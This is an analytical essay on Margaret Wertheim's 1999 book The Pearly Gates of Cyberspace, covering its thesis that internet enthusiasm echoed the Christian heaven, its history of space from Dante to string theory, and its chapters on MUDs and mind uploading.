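# Margaret Wertheim's "The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace" (1999): argument, structure and reception

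## The book's thesis and the internet culture of the 1990s

*The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace: A History of Space from Dante to the Internet* is a 1999 book by the Australian-born science writer Margaret Wertheim. It traces Western ideas about space from the heaven and hell of medieval Christianity through modern physics to cyberspace, the shared world that people seem to enter when they communicate through networked computers. Wertheim wrote it during the first wave of public excitement about the internet, to explain that excitement. She argues that many enthusiasts of the 1990s treated the network as a technological substitute for the Christian heaven, and that a long change in how the West pictures space had left people wanting such a substitute.

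Wertheim has one degree in pure and applied physics and another in pure mathematics and computing, according to PBS's *About Margaret Wertheim*, and by the late 1990s she had worked as a science writer for fifteen years. Her earlier book, *Pythagoras' Trousers* (1995), is a history of physics, religion and women, in which she traced the exclusion of women from physics to the discipline's origins in the half-mystical number philosophy of Pythagoras. In a June 1999 newspaper column, *From Plato to Porno*, the media scholar McKenzie Wark reports that in *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* Wertheim also starts with Pythagoras when she traces the Western longing for a purer world than this one.

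Doubleday published the book in Australia, Virago in Britain and W. W. Norton in the United States, all in 1999. Kirkus Reviews' *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* gives 1 April as the publication date of the Norton edition. Each edition has 336 pages, according to a library record for Norton's (*The pearly gates of cyberspace*, 1999), Tofts's *Okay, how is cyberspace like Heaven* for Doubleday's, and Physics World's *Soul-searching on the Internet* (1999) for Virago's.

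### The talk that Wertheim answers

The novelist William Gibson coined the word "cyberspace" in his fiction, and his *Neuromancer* (1984) made it famous. In a passage from Richard Shand's collection of quotations at The WELL, Gibson describes a "consensual hallucination" that billions of people experience daily, a landscape of light drawn from the data in every computer. Gibson's hero, Case, plugs his nervous system into it. Edwards (2000) points out how biblical the story is in *The pearly gates of cyberspace*, a review for the *Christian Century*. Case suffers a "Fall" out of cyberspace and back into the "meat" of his body, while another character, Dixie Flatline, continues to exist only inside the network.

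Non-fiction writers soon adopted this picture of cyberspace. Michael Benedikt edited an early anthology, *Cyberspace: First Steps* (1991), and his introduction calls cyberspace a "parallel universe" that the world's computers create and sustain. He also compares it with the Heavenly City, or New Jerusalem, which the Book of Revelation promises to the faithful, with streets of gold and no need of sun or moon. Benedikt writes that images of such a city in both East and West share weightlessness, radiance, cleanliness, good government and an escape from nature. He also had more ordinary hopes about paper and traffic. He thought that if information could travel without trucks and aircraft, cyberspace would clean up town and countryside, "redeeming them" from airports and long commutes. The Electronic Labyrinth, a University of Virginia website, credits Benedikt with the idea that the move to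 cyberspace gives solid form to an age-old desire for the Heavenly City.

Two more people appear in Wertheim's introduction, according to *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace* (2010), a blogger's summary with page numbers. One is Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of *Wired* magazine, who said, "I have experienced soul-data through silicon." The remark comes from Barlow, Birkerts and colleagues' *What Are We Doing On-Line*, a four-way discussion that *Harper's Magazine* printed in August 1995. Kelly was replying to the critic Sven Birkerts, who had just complained that wires carry data and nothing of the soul. "Soul-data" was Birkerts's word for something he believed no network would transmit. Kelly then turned to communication, saying that people online were inventing new kinds of language and that a reader absorbed in a book is already in cyberspace, in the same place as someone on the telephone.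 He was certainly claiming spiritual depth for the network, but his reply did not promise life after death, so it is rather weak evidence that he saw a heaven there.

Wertheim also quotes the philosopher Michael Heim, who describes a fascination with computers "more deeply spiritual than utilitarian" and a love affair in which we seek "a home for the mind and heart". The wording differs slightly in Heim's *The Erotic Ontology of Cyberspace* (1993), where the fascination is "more erotic than sensuous, more spiritual than utilitarian". Heim draws mainly on Plato there, taking from him the idea of eros as a longing that starts from a sense of lack and climbs from bodies towards ideas, and he calls cyberspace "Platonism as a working product". But he also compares computer users to moths at a flame and warns that there may be no home behind the lights. Wertheim could fairly cite him as someone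 who had noticed the spiritual appeal of computers, but he was analysing that appeal as much as he was feeling it.

Shand's collection at The WELL includes plainer expressions of enthusiasm. Nichole Stenger, a contributor to Benedikt's anthology, promised that "we will all become angels, and for eternity". The game designer Brian Moriarty told a developers' conference in 1996 that setting up an e-mail account or a personal website was a spiritual act.

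Other authors were studying the same way of thinking. David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997) traced Western technological ambition to medieval hopes of redemption, Erik Davis's *Techgnosis* (1998) followed mysticism and magic into the information age, and N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) examined how information came to seem separable from bodies. Edwards groups Wertheim with Davis and Hayles because all three compare computer culture with ancient Gnostic and Platonic beliefs. Wertheim differs from the others in basing her explanation on the history of ideas about space.

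### Three claims

Wertheim's thesis breaks down into three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest:

1. Enthusiasts speak of cyberspace as earlier Christians spoke of heaven.
2. They find a ready audience because modern science left no place for the soul.
3. Cyberspace is a real space that physics does not describe.

Wertheim's comparison with heaven concerns what people say about cyberspace and hope for from it. In a passage that Tofts quotes, she grants that cyberspace is "not a religious construct per se", but proposes that one way to understand it is as an attempt to build "a technological substitute for the Christian space of Heaven". On her account, early Christians and the promoters of cyberspace both promise a realm above the troubles of the material world, full of light, where people will live as equals and friends. She finds this paradoxical, since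 the new heaven is secular and its gates are electronic doors with labels such as ".com" and ".edu" (p. 22). The quotations from Benedikt, Stenger and others are the right kind of evidence for this comparison, and they establish that such talk existed. However, they come from writers, designers and editors, so they provide little evidence about the millions of people who went online to send mail or buy books.

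With the soul, Wertheim turns to causes, and most of her history supports this part of the argument. Medieval Christians, she says, held to dualism, the view that reality has a material part and a spiritual or mental part, and they gave each its own space. Their physical universe was finite, so they could imagine room beyond it for God and the dead. When the new science extended physical space without limit, it left no such room. *Lost in Space* (Wertheim, 2014), a later essay on the same history, adds that people increasingly counted a thing as real only if they could locate it in physical space, which nobody can do for a soul. The result is monism, the view that reality has only one part, in this case the physical. Wertheim warns against the common habit of calling modern science dualistic (p. 34), because its world picture admits only the physical. She calls the failure to find a place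 for the self "one of the premier pathologies of modern Western culture" (p. 38), and she thinks it drives people to look elsewhere for what is missing. Computer networks then supplied a space without matter that came out of science itself.

To connect that history to the internet boom, Wertheim relies on a principle about technology, which the 2010 summary quotes from page 27: "People will only adopt a technology if it resonates with a latent desire." This step in her argument is weak. Once a technology has succeeded, one can nearly always find some desire that it satisfied, and the principle gives no way to distinguish a longing for the soul's lost home from a liking for cheap, quick letters. In the *Harper's* discussion, published before her book, the writer Mark Slouka had attributed the rush online largely to money, citing an estimate that the new technologies would bring in $3.5 trillion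 of business, and to the need to persuade people to buy. Both accounts could be true, in which case Wertheim's history would explain the religious tone of the enthusiasm better than its size.

In her remaining claim, Wertheim gives her own view of what cyberspace is, regardless of what the enthusiasts think. She accepts that the network runs on chips and cables that obey the laws of physics, but argues that those laws do not describe the place where people meet when they use it. Jon Katz, in Slashdot's *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace*, quotes her calling cyberspace emergent, "something that is more than the sum of its parts". One example is a MUD, or multi-user domain, a shared online world, usually made of text, in which players take on characters. Two players on different continents can talk in the same room of a MUD, yet an engineer could follow every signal between their machines without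 finding that room.

Wertheim takes seriously the objection that cyberspace is only called a space for convenience. According to Metanexus' review of the book, she replies (p. 230) that it is a legitimate instance of space and lists other accepted uses of the word that involve no ordinary geometry, such as personal space and mental space. She says cyberspace adds "a collective mental arena, a space one can share with other minds" (p. 233). The list shows that English speakers use the word broadly, but it is weaker evidence that all these spaces exist in the sense that a room does. If a shared mental arena is enough, Kelly's telephone call also qualifies. Much then depends on how strongly one reads "real". On a modest reading, people do things together online that a description of the hardware would leave out, and few would dispute that. Wertheim claims more, because she offers cyberspace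 as a reason to doubt that the physical world is the whole of reality.

### Late Rome, and Wertheim's own position

Wertheim writes that infinite physical space was scientific orthodoxy by the end of the eighteenth century, two hundred years before the internet boom, so the displacement of the soul cannot by itself explain the internet culture of the 1990s. To explain the timing, she compares the United States of her day with the last centuries of the Roman Empire, a comparison she takes from the Italian novelist and critic Umberto Eco. Both societies, she says, were fragmented and unequal and had stopped believing in themselves; "ours also seems to be a society past its peak" (p. 21). The New Jerusalem had a special appeal in a collapsing empire. Pizzichini explains in *Virtually Heaven*, a review for the *Financial Times*, that for Wertheim this promise set Christianity apart from the other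 obscure sects of the time. Americans were also looking to religion for new grounding when cyberspace arrived.

Wertheim's comparison with Rome is historically loose. Rome's troubles included a failing state, but Katz, who took up the comparison in Slashdot's *The Net as the New Jerusalem* during the 2000 presidential campaign, described his country's sense of disintegration alongside "a surreal air of prosperity". The likeness therefore has to rest on a loss of purpose, which is much harder to date or measure than a loss of territory. Slouka also suspected a link between social disintegration and the appeal of alternative worlds, though his argument did not depend on Rome or the history of physics. He had told the *Harper's* forum that such worlds grow more attractive as families and communities break up and developers pave over the places people love.

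Wertheim shares the enthusiasts' feeling that something is missing from the scientific picture, but doubts that a computer network can supply it. Readers could easily mistake her argument for praise of the internet, as the blogger behind the 2010 summary did at first. The blogger then found her saying of the turn to a digital paradise for souls, "I see this trend as inherently problematic." Mitchell, reviewing the book for *Spike Magazine*, also describes her as ambivalent: she is sceptical of the utopian promises, yet welcomes cyberspace as the start of a break with a purely physical view of ourselves.

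Cyberspace itself fills only about the last third of the book. The eight chapters run as follows:

- "Soul-Space" tours the medieval realm of God and the dead, with Dante's *Divine Comedy* as the guide.
- "Physical Space" covers the space of bodies and measurement, which Giotto and later painters learned to depict before scientists accepted it.
- "Celestial Space" follows the astronomers who joined the earth and the heavens into one continuous domain, a process that ends with Newton.
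- "Relativistic Space" deals with Einstein and the expanding universe, in which space acquires a history.
- "Hyperspace" turns to theories with more than the familiar dimensions, where matter itself becomes folded space.
- "Cyberspace" describes the growth of the network and defends the use of the word "space" for it.
- "Cyber Soul-Space" examines dreams of digital immortality, including the copying of minds into computers.
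- "Cyber-Utopia" weighs the promise that life online will produce better communities.

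## From Dante's heaven to hyperspace

### A universe with an outside

Wertheim's history starts from the universe of the *Divine Comedy*, which Dante wrote in the early fourteenth century. Medieval scholars had taken its layout from the Greeks. The earth sat at the centre, and concentric spheres turned around it, carrying the moon, the sun, the planets and the stars. Things on earth were mixtures of earth, air, fire and water, and they decayed, while the heavenly bodies were made of a fifth element, the aether, and never changed. The outermost sphere, the primum mobile, enclosed the others. Aristotle had argued that space and time stopped there, and medieval diagrams show the Empyrean, the heaven of God and the blessed, beyond it.

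Height in this universe had a moral meaning, since each sphere was purer than the one beneath it. Wertheim calls this arrangement a "vector of grace" in her later essay *Lost in Space*. In Dante's poem, the earth recoiled when Satan fell from heaven, leaving a funnel-shaped hell in the northern hemisphere with Satan stuck at the exact centre of the globe. The displaced earth rose in the south as the mountain of purgatory. In hell, the worse the sin, the nearer the sinner lies to the centre. As Pizzichini explains, Wertheim compares sin to gravity. It pulls the soul down, and Dante sheds it on the mountain until he is light enough to rise. Wertheim concludes that "the very structure of the space encodes the spiritual transformation being enacted".

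In the medieval Christian view, the physical universe had an edge, so the soul had somewhere to go beyond it. Up and down also differed in kind, which gave the soul a direction to travel in. The next four chapters describe how Europeans gave up both ideas.

### Painters and the void

Early medieval painters followed the same scheme, sizing figures by holiness, with Christ largest and ordinary people smallest, and using gold and blue backgrounds to stand for heaven. Their pictures had almost no depth. Giotto broke with this in his frescoes for the Arena Chapel in Padua, finished in about 1305. His scenes from the life of Christ show Christ, angels and ordinary people at one scale, as solid figures on the ground, among hills, animals and buildings. In some frescoes he painted shadows to match the light from the real windows.

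Giotto gave up the older manner gradually. *Lost in Space* reproduces his Last Judgement, from the same chapel, as a fine example of medieval spatial representation. Giotto thus used two kinds of space in a single room, and the division suits the subjects, since Christ's life took place on earth and the Last Judgement belongs to the end of the world.

A generation before, the Franciscan friar Roger Bacon had asked the Church for pictures that looked three-dimensional, in the *Opus Majus*, which he addressed to Pope Clement IV in 1267. Wertheim's *The Illusionistic Magic of Geometric Figuring* (2007) presents his plan as a response to the failure of the Seventh Crusade in 1254. Bacon reasoned that God had used geometry to make the world, so painters who followed geometry, a method he called geometric figuring, would show creation truthfully. He also thought that people who saw, for example,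 Christ raising Lazarus painted this way would believe they were present, and that unbelievers would convert. Wertheim therefore calls him "the first champion of virtual reality". She also describes the Arena Chapel as a "hyper-linked virtual reality", a phrase that the Australian arts magazine RealTime quotes.

Bacon put spiritual understanding above the spectacle, writing that the sight would be most beautiful when it roused people to contemplate the spiritual and literal meaning of scripture. In Wertheim's account, the pictures eventually had the opposite effect, because painters and their patrons grew more interested in what the bodily eye could see. *Moderating Our Informational Desires* (2010), another page by the blogger who summarised her introduction, reports her contrast with Islamic art. Muslim artists also had advanced geometry, but they used it for tiled patterns that suggested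 a divine order rather than to imitate scenes. Realistic painting therefore required a desire for illusion as well as a knowledge of geometry.

Over the next two centuries they perfected it as linear perspective. A painter fixes one position for the viewer's eye, makes receding lines meet at a single point, and shrinks objects in proportion to their distance. The gaps between objects follow the same rules. The viewer sees a continuous, measurable space that would remain if the figures were removed.

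Educated Europeans did not yet believe that the real world was like this. Aristotle had held that empty space was impossible. He defined a thing's place as the inner surface of whatever surrounded it, as the inside of a jar is the place of the wine, so place had no volume. In *The Light of the Lord*, written in Spain in the early fifteenth century, the Jewish philosopher Hasdai Crescas argued against Aristotle that a void which bodies could occupy was possible. Few scholars followed Crescas. In *Lost in Space* Wertheim cites the historian of science Max Jammer, who found that Euclidean space, the uniform three-dimensional space of school geometry, did not seem reasonable to most thinkers until the seventeenth century.

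The art historian Samuel Edgerton argued in *The Heritage of Giotto's Geometry* (1991) that the change eventually came because Europeans learned to see Euclidean space in paintings, which prepared them to accept it as physics. Wertheim adopts his thesis. According to *The Void* (2010), the same blogger's notes on the end of the chapter, she grants that artists were not solely responsible for the modern idea of space. But she holds that scientific discoveries alone cannot explain so large a psychological shift, and that the physicists' revolution would not have happened without the painters.

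The dates fit Edgerton's thesis, and Wertheim supports it well in *Lost in Space* by pointing out that astronomers were under no pressure to rethink the universe, since the old earth-centred model still gave reasonable predictions. However, painters and physicists both drew on the Greek geometry that Europeans had recovered in the Middle Ages, so a common source could explain why one group followed the other. Crescas also fits the thesis poorly, because he reached the idea of empty space by argument, some decades before Italian writers set down the rules of perspective. Pictures probably made Euclidean space familiar, but the order of events is not enough to show that physics needed them.

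The chapter ends with Galileo, who made the void part of science. As Wertheim presents his view, the real world consists of bodies moving through empty space, and colours, smells, tastes and sounds are by-products. She then asks how beings with feelings and longings could belong in so sterile a place. This problem does not depend on the size of the universe, since it would arise even in a small one if the only real properties were shape, position and motion.

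### One space for earth and sky

Physical space still covered only the earth, which remained separate from the sky. Wertheim again finds that a painter bridged this division before the astronomers did. In the *Disputa*, a fresco of about 1510 in the Vatican, Raphael used a single perspective scheme to show an assembly of theologians on earth and the inhabitants of heaven above them. Wertheim says he united the two realms, though imperfectly. Piero Scaruffi's *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace*, a summary from 2015, reports that she treats the fresco as the first painting to show heaven and earth in the same manner.

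Nicholas of Cusa, a German cardinal, had already gone further in *On Learned Ignorance* (1440). He argued that the universe has neither a centre nor an outer boundary, since either would be an absolute. He rejected the crystal spheres, held that the stars and planets were made of ordinary matter, and suggested that other stars had inhabitants. All positions in his universe were equal. Wertheim reads the earth's loss of the central position as a promotion, though popular histories often describe it as a humiliation. The centre had been the lowest and dirtiest part of the medieval universe, with hell inside it, and Cusa raised the earth to the rank of the stars. Copernicus later raised it in the same way by making it one planet among several, although he kept an outer sphere of fixed stars.

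Wertheim stresses that these men were defending religion. Johannes Kepler, who worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits, had wanted to be a theologian and was glad to find that God "is being celebrated in astronomy". She compares the first users of the telescope to people exploring cyberspace in the 1990s. Both groups looked through an instrument into a space they could not physically enter and were only beginning to sense how large it was.

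Isaac Newton joined earth and sky with a single law. Every body attracts every other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance. The moon is about sixty times as far from the earth's centre as an apple in a tree, so the earth's pull should accelerate it about 3,600 times less, which is roughly the acceleration that keeps it in orbit. If one rule covers both the apple and the moon, the moon must be ordinary matter. Wertheim adds that once astronomers gave up the division between earth and sky, they had no reason to think physical space ended.

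Newton saw the danger to religion and tried to counter it by giving space itself a religious meaning. He called space God's sensorium, the medium through which God perceives and acts on everything. He also argued that space must be infinite because God is everywhere. In *Lost in Space*, Wertheim says that Newton, as president of the Royal Society, needed a cosmology that the public and the King could accept, and that he also needed a reason to accept the void himself. Soon after Newton's death, less religious thinkers kept his equations and dropped the sensorium. According to Metanexus, Wertheim calls the result the first purely physical world picture in history.

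By this point in the book, the cosmos has lost the two medieval features that favored the soul. Nicholas of Cusa's claim that all positions are equal removed the difference between up and down, and Newton's successors removed the outer edge. The next two chapters describe a different kind of change, as physicists begin to treat space as something with properties and a history.

### Curved, expanding and folded space

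Newton's physics explained how the universe runs but not how it began, which suited Christians because they could still credit God with creating it. Immanuel Kant started to close this gap in the eighteenth century, when he speculated that the solar system had formed gradually by natural processes. Albert Einstein and Edwin Hubble extended the question to the universe as a whole.

In Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), observers who move relative to one another measure different distances and durations, and Wertheim concludes that each person occupies a private space and time. In his general theory (1915), matter bends space and time together. A planet follows the straightest available path through a curved region, and we experience the curvature as gravity. Space therefore affects how matter moves, whereas Newton had treated it as a passive container. Einstein's equations also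 implied that the universe should expand or contract. He distrusted this result and adjusted the equations to keep the universe still, but in 1929 Hubble found that distant galaxies are moving away from us. Space itself is growing and carrying the galaxies with it, by a billion billion cubic light years every day according to Wertheim. Physicists could now trace the expansion back to a beginning, the big bang, and Wertheim presents their account as a rival to the creation story in Genesis.

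She finds little comfort in that story. Modern cosmologists assume that the universe is much the same everywhere on the largest scale, and she argues that people who live in such a universe have "no place to go". The argument can seem to confuse direction in space with direction in life, since a person may have a purpose without any view about the shape of the cosmos. It has some force for people who had used a map like Dante's, where the way to God led upwards. But relativity did not overturn that map, since Cusa's universe already had no top or bottom.

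*Lost in Space* adds a different objection to relativity, about freedom. Physicists can describe all of time as one four-dimensional block in which past and future are equally fixed. Wertheim argues that nothing really happens in such a universe, whereas a Christian soul must be able to choose between salvation and damnation. The problem is older than Einstein, since Newton's laws also fix the future given the present. Her objection is also hard to reconcile with the big bang, because her book emphasises that physicists gave space a history, while the essay says that the same theory abolishes history. Both readings are possible, which suggests that the equations alone do not determine what a universe means for the people in it.

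The chapter on hyperspace begins with artists and mystics. Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884) describes creatures confined to two dimensions, and H. G. Wells treated time as a fourth dimension in *The Time Machine* (1895). For a while, extra dimensions seemed to offer a new place for the spirit. The Russian mystic P. D. Ouspensky promised that people who learned to perceive them would gain "higher emotion" and mystical wisdom.

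Physicists wanted extra dimensions for another purpose, to explain electromagnetism. In 1919 the German mathematician Theodor Kaluza rewrote Einstein's equations for five dimensions. Describing the shape of four-dimensional space-time takes ten numbers at each point, and a fifth dimension raises the total to fifteen. Ten of the fifteen still describe gravity, four behave just like the electromagnetic field, and one is left over. Electromagnetism could therefore be a ripple in a dimension that nobody sees. The Swedish physicist Oskar Klein later proposed that the extra dimension is curled up too tightly to notice. Physics World picks out Wertheim's anecdote that Kaluza, who could not swim, studied the theory of swimming, then threw himself into the sea and swam.

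String theorists carried the programme further, to ten or eleven dimensions, and tried to derive all forces and particles from the geometry of space. Newton had needed matter, space and force, but in the theories Wertheim describes only space remains, and a proton or a person is a complicated fold in it. She compares this to origami and borrows the physicist Paul Davies's phrase "structured nothingness". She warns against taking it as good news for the spirit. A theory without fundamental matter may sound spiritual because Westerners have long opposed spirit to matter, but she writes that "We are dissolved in space", and everything in the theory still belongs to one physical category.

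This final step has much weaker support than the earlier ones. Astronomers had tested Newton's gravity and Einstein's curvature against observation, whereas string theory had no experimental confirmation when Wertheim wrote. She also makes clear that she objects to physicists who treat their geometry as the whole of reality, not to the geometry itself.

### Does infinite space leave the soul nowhere to be?

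The whole history supports Wertheim's claim about the soul. In the scientific picture, she writes in a passage that MIT Technology Review's *Dogs and Gods Both Welcome* (1999) quotes, "there is literally no place within this scheme for anything like a spirit". In steps, her inference runs as follows:

1. Physical space is infinite and uniform, so it has no outside and no special region for souls.
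2. Whatever is real must have a location in physical space.
3. The soul therefore has nowhere to be, and cannot be real.

The argument depends almost entirely on the rule about location. If the rule is true, a finite universe would not help the soul, because a heaven outside physical space would still have no location in it. If the rule is false, infinite space is no threat to the soul, just as it is no threat to numbers, which have no location either. In 1917 Einstein proposed a universe that had a finite volume but no edge, because it curved round on itself, and his model provides a test. If the extent of space alone had excluded the soul, a finite universe should have made room for it again.

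Wertheim's own writing gives the best reasons to doubt that the inference is a logical one. She writes in the book that the West had located its spiritual space "metaphorically speaking, up there beyond the stars", and that heaven was "strictly speaking, outside space and time", which left medieval scholars puzzling over how the risen body could be there. In *Lost in Space* she says that no medieval scholar placed heaven literally beyond the stars. If heaven's location was only metaphorical, astronomers could not have displaced it. MIT Technology Review's reviewer took her to mean that science had demoted heaven from "a real celestial place" to a metaphor. Her central passage does invite that reading, but the reading conflicts with her own account of the scholars.

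Descartes is a second difficulty. He divided reality into extended matter, which science would describe, and a realm of thought without extension. According to Wertheim, he did this to protect the soul from mathematical law. Because such a mind takes up no space, it can exist however far matter extends. Newton also combined infinite space with a devout belief in God, and a Zócalo Public Square notice for one of Wertheim's lectures states that at the birth of modern science "no one imagined" that science described the whole of reality. The combination has survived into modern times. When Wertheim discussed space and religion on BBC radio in February 1999 (listed in Braggoscope's *Space in Religion and Science*, 1999), her fellow guest was John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Canon Theologian of Liverpool.

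Critics of Descartes found a more damaging problem in how the soul acts on the body. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how a soul without extension could move a body. Her question concerns what a soul could do in a world where bodies push other bodies according to fixed laws, not whether the universe has room for souls, and it would be just as hard to answer in Dante's universe. Wertheim acknowledges this rival explanation in *Lost in Space*, where she observes that historians often blame mechanism for the decline of the soul and overlook the part played by space. In a later essay for *Aeon*, which the Institute For Figuring quotes, she calls the new geometric idea of space "arguably more important" than the mechanical account of nature. Her history shows that the two arrived together, which makes it hard to say which contributed more to the soul's decline.

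The inference is more convincing as a claim about what people found easy to believe. In a finite universe, Christians could imagine travelling up through the spheres and out at the top, even if a theologian would have told them not to take the journey literally. Once the universe had no top, "beyond" no longer referred to a place they could picture. Wertheim often argues in these terms herself. She writes that liberal theologians still speak of a realm beyond the material one, but that it has become harder to say what they mean. The location rule also works as a habit of mind that spread with the success of physics, though no physicist proved it.

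Wertheim's claim about belief needs evidence about the wider public, but her chapters deal mostly with painters, philosophers and physicists. *Lost in Space* does look at the public, though what it finds only partly supports her case. She points out that more than twenty million people bought *The Celestine Prophecy*, a novel in which souls cross to a higher plane, and that belief in astral planes and past lives seems to be growing. She takes this as a rejection of the purely physical picture, but it also shows that many people can live in an infinite universe and still believe in other worlds. Her history fits the educated minority who took their idea of reality from physics, but it may fit the rest of the population poorly.

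Wertheim notes that some cultures place the spiritual realm in dreams or in a mythical past that remains in touch with the present. This comparison could test the claim that the West lost its spiritual space because it had tied that space to the sky. If the claim is right, those cultures should be able to accept modern astronomy with much less distress, but checking this would require evidence of how they received it.

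Wertheim rejects the conclusion that the soul is unreal by denying that something must have a location to be real. She reports that after her lectures a young man sometimes asks her to prove that the self exists. She replies that if it does not, then neither does his, and takes the next question. Her answer is quick but makes a fair point, because people are surer of their own thoughts and feelings than of any theory that would require these to have a location. It does not show that the self could survive without a body, as Christians had hoped the soul could. Her view of how the self relates to the body has also changed. In the book she agrees with Descartes that, in a sense, she is "first and foremost an immaterial being", while in an interview recorded in 2015, On Being's *The Grandeur and Limits of Science* (2017), she says that "we are, first and foremost, embodied beings".

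## Cyberspace as a substitute for heaven

### A place outside the laws of motion

Wertheim argues that physics left the soul without a place, then turns to cyberspace, which she thinks physics does not cover. Richard Bartle, co-creator of the first MUD, posted her chapter "Cyberspace" online in 1999 as *The Pearly Gates of Cyberspace Hat*. The chapter starts by comparing the growth of the internet to the big bang. At the end of 1969, the American military's ARPANET linked four sites. Ten years later it linked 61. By late 1998, when Wertheim was writing, the internet had more than 37 million host computers and the Web was gaining about a million pages a day. She calls this growth the creation of space, because the network was not spreading into a region that already existed.

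Wertheim's case that cyberspace is a real place rests first on location and movement. She argues that when people go online, their bodies stay in their chairs, but some part of them enters an arena with its own logic and geography. Neither Newton's laws nor Einstein's describe the move from one website to the next, and no ruler can measure it. The extra dimensions of string theory don't contain websites either. Wertheim accepts Hayles's point that people reach cyberspace only through their eyes, ears and hands, but still insists that "cyberspace is a real place. I am there", adding, "whatever this statement may ultimately turn out to mean".

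Independence from the laws of motion is too common to support Wertheim's claim that cyberspace lies beyond physics. Few chess players think the game takes them beyond physics, even though those laws do not explain why a bishop moves diagonally.

Wertheim's examples of other spaces are stronger, at least those she takes from science. One is phase space, in which each point represents a complete state of a system. A pendulum needs two axes, for its angle and speed, and as it swings, its state traces a closed loop. A phase space is not a physical place, but it has exact positions and paths. Cyberspace has a comparable structure, since one can count the links between two web pages. Calling it a "space" is therefore more than a loose figure of speech, although this structure is much closer to a mathematician's space than to Dante's heaven.

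Unlike a phase space, cyberspace offers company. Wertheim credits Freud with bringing the mind back into scientific discussion, but she finds psychotherapy lonely because patients work on their own minds one at a time. She thinks many people also want a mental space they can share, and cites the popularity of psychic hotlines and spirit channelling in the United States. Cyberspace gives them such a space while they are still alive.

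### The MUD and the medieval afterlife

The MUD is her main example. A player enters by typing a name and a short description, and becomes that character, such as a Klingon or "an intelligent mushroom that babbles inanely". Players can also build private rooms by describing them, such as a tree house lined with books, and the citizens of one MUD built a museum, a university and a rain forest. The world depends on the players' agreement to take one another's characters seriously, and one player's actions can affect hundreds of others. Players who lose a character after hundreds of hours say they feel "gutted", and Bartle says in the book that no other word describes how awful it is.

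Wertheim concedes that such worlds do not require computers. In the 1980s she spent most of a year playing Russia in the board game Diplomacy, and she attended the final session as "The Tsarina", in a velvet crinoline and tiara. She still remembered the pang of an ally's betrayal. In her view, the network adds safety and easy access. She describes Bruno Beloff, a computer analyst who liked to walk along Brighton Pier naked and painted as a zebra while his girlfriend watched for the police. On FurryMuck, a MUD of talking animals, thousands of people could play animals without having to watch for the police.

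Wertheim calls the *Divine Comedy* "a genuine medieval MUD". Dante's afterlife has numbered levels and creatures such as Geryon, part man and part serpent, who would fit in on FurryMuck. Virgil, who guides Dante through hell and purgatory, is her model of a virtual friend. Players in many MUDs work their way up to the rank of "wizard", as Dante climbs towards the blessed. She also likens Dante scholars, who search the poem for hidden numerical patterns, to hackers.

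MUDs resemble the *Comedy* in their scenery. But Wertheim also explains that a novelist gives readers a finished world, while MUD players keep making theirs, and by that test the *Comedy* is like a novel. Players also rise by skill, while Dante rises by shedding sin, a difference that becomes important when Wertheim judges the cyber-soul.

She also believes that playing a character can do people good. Her best example comes from the MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, who had studied MUD players since the early 1990s. Robert, a college freshman with an alcoholic father, at one point spent more than 120 hours a week online. He then began running a new MUD, gained a sense of control, and told Turkle that the computer was practice for closer relationships in real life. Wertheim also welcomes the many young men who played women, because labels such as "male" and "straight" lose some of their power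 where nobody can check them. She acknowledges that role-playing can also do harm, and describes a New York psychiatrist on CompuServe who posed as "Joan", a disabled woman, and won the intimate trust of women who were shocked to learn the truth.

Turkle went further and proposed that people online live "parallel identities, parallel lives", like a computer user with several windows open. One player asked why the self with a body should rank above the selves without one. Wertheim answers that the self with the body really dies, feels pain, and depends for care on other people, whom it cannot shut out by logging off. She also asks who should stand trial if one of a person's selves commits murder. Her sister, the philosopher Christine Wertheim, also objects that talk of remaking oneself online hides how hard it is to change a character formed by upbringing, society and genes.

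Wertheim prefers the idea of one fluid self that "leaks out" into letters and phone calls as well as MUDs, joining people in a web of relationships. This is more believable than Turkle's account, but it makes cyberspace less novel, since people have extended themselves through letters for centuries. Wertheim also sets a limit on the idea. She describes a "self-space" that everyone occupies, but says plainly that her self exists only because a body grounds it.

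### The cyber-soul

Wertheim believes that cyberspace is a real, immaterial place, and that science had left people wanting such a place. In the chapter "Cyber Soul-Space", she reports other people's hope of living there for ever in order to criticise it.

*Cyber Soul-Space* (2010), by the blogger who also summarised her introduction, sets out the religious parallels. Wertheim reads the Book of Revelation as a promise of escape from "earthly squalor and chaos" and above all from the limits of the body. She describes the New Jerusalem as "a place of knowing", which makes it similar to Benedikt's city of information. Medieval theologians also promised the saved a "glorified body" that would be free from the limits of mortal flesh and never decay. An online character can look like a version of this body because it does not age or fall ill.

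The people Wertheim quotes fit her argument to varying degrees. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the internet "a syncretic version of Christian ritual". But he then asked why people so often speak of computers in terms of transcendence and answered that the idea was Christian, so he was explaining the habit much as Wertheim does. Mark Pesce, who helped create VRML, a language for building three-dimensional scenes on the Web, spoke of "the divine parts of ourselves, that we invoke in that space" and compared his community's shared vision to the Holy Grail. However, a profile at Techgnosis describes him as a technopagan, part of a movement that tries to revive Europe's pre-Christian religions. Stenger's promise that we would all become angels comes closest to the Christian heaven. She thought cyberspace offered ideal conditions for a "hierophany", the historian of religion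 Mircea Eliade's word for the sacred breaking into the ordinary world.

Only some of these religious feelings concern heaven. Wertheim traces them all to "a deep current of dualism" in Western culture, which links the immaterial with the spirit. This explanation covers both Pesce and Stenger, though it makes the Christian heaven one example of a wider pattern.

Mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, turns this hope into a technical proposal. Wertheim discusses two scientists who took it seriously, Marvin Minsky of MIT and the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) writes that a "DNA tape" of about a billion bits controls how each human being is built, and that learning then stores more information in the changeable connections between cells. Edwards explains that advocates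 of uploading equate a person's identity with such information and regard the brain as the machine that happens to run it. On this view, engineers would only have to read the information out of the brain and load it into longer-lasting silicon. Metanexus reports that Wertheim also covers "cyber-resurrection", the idea of reconstructing people who have died.

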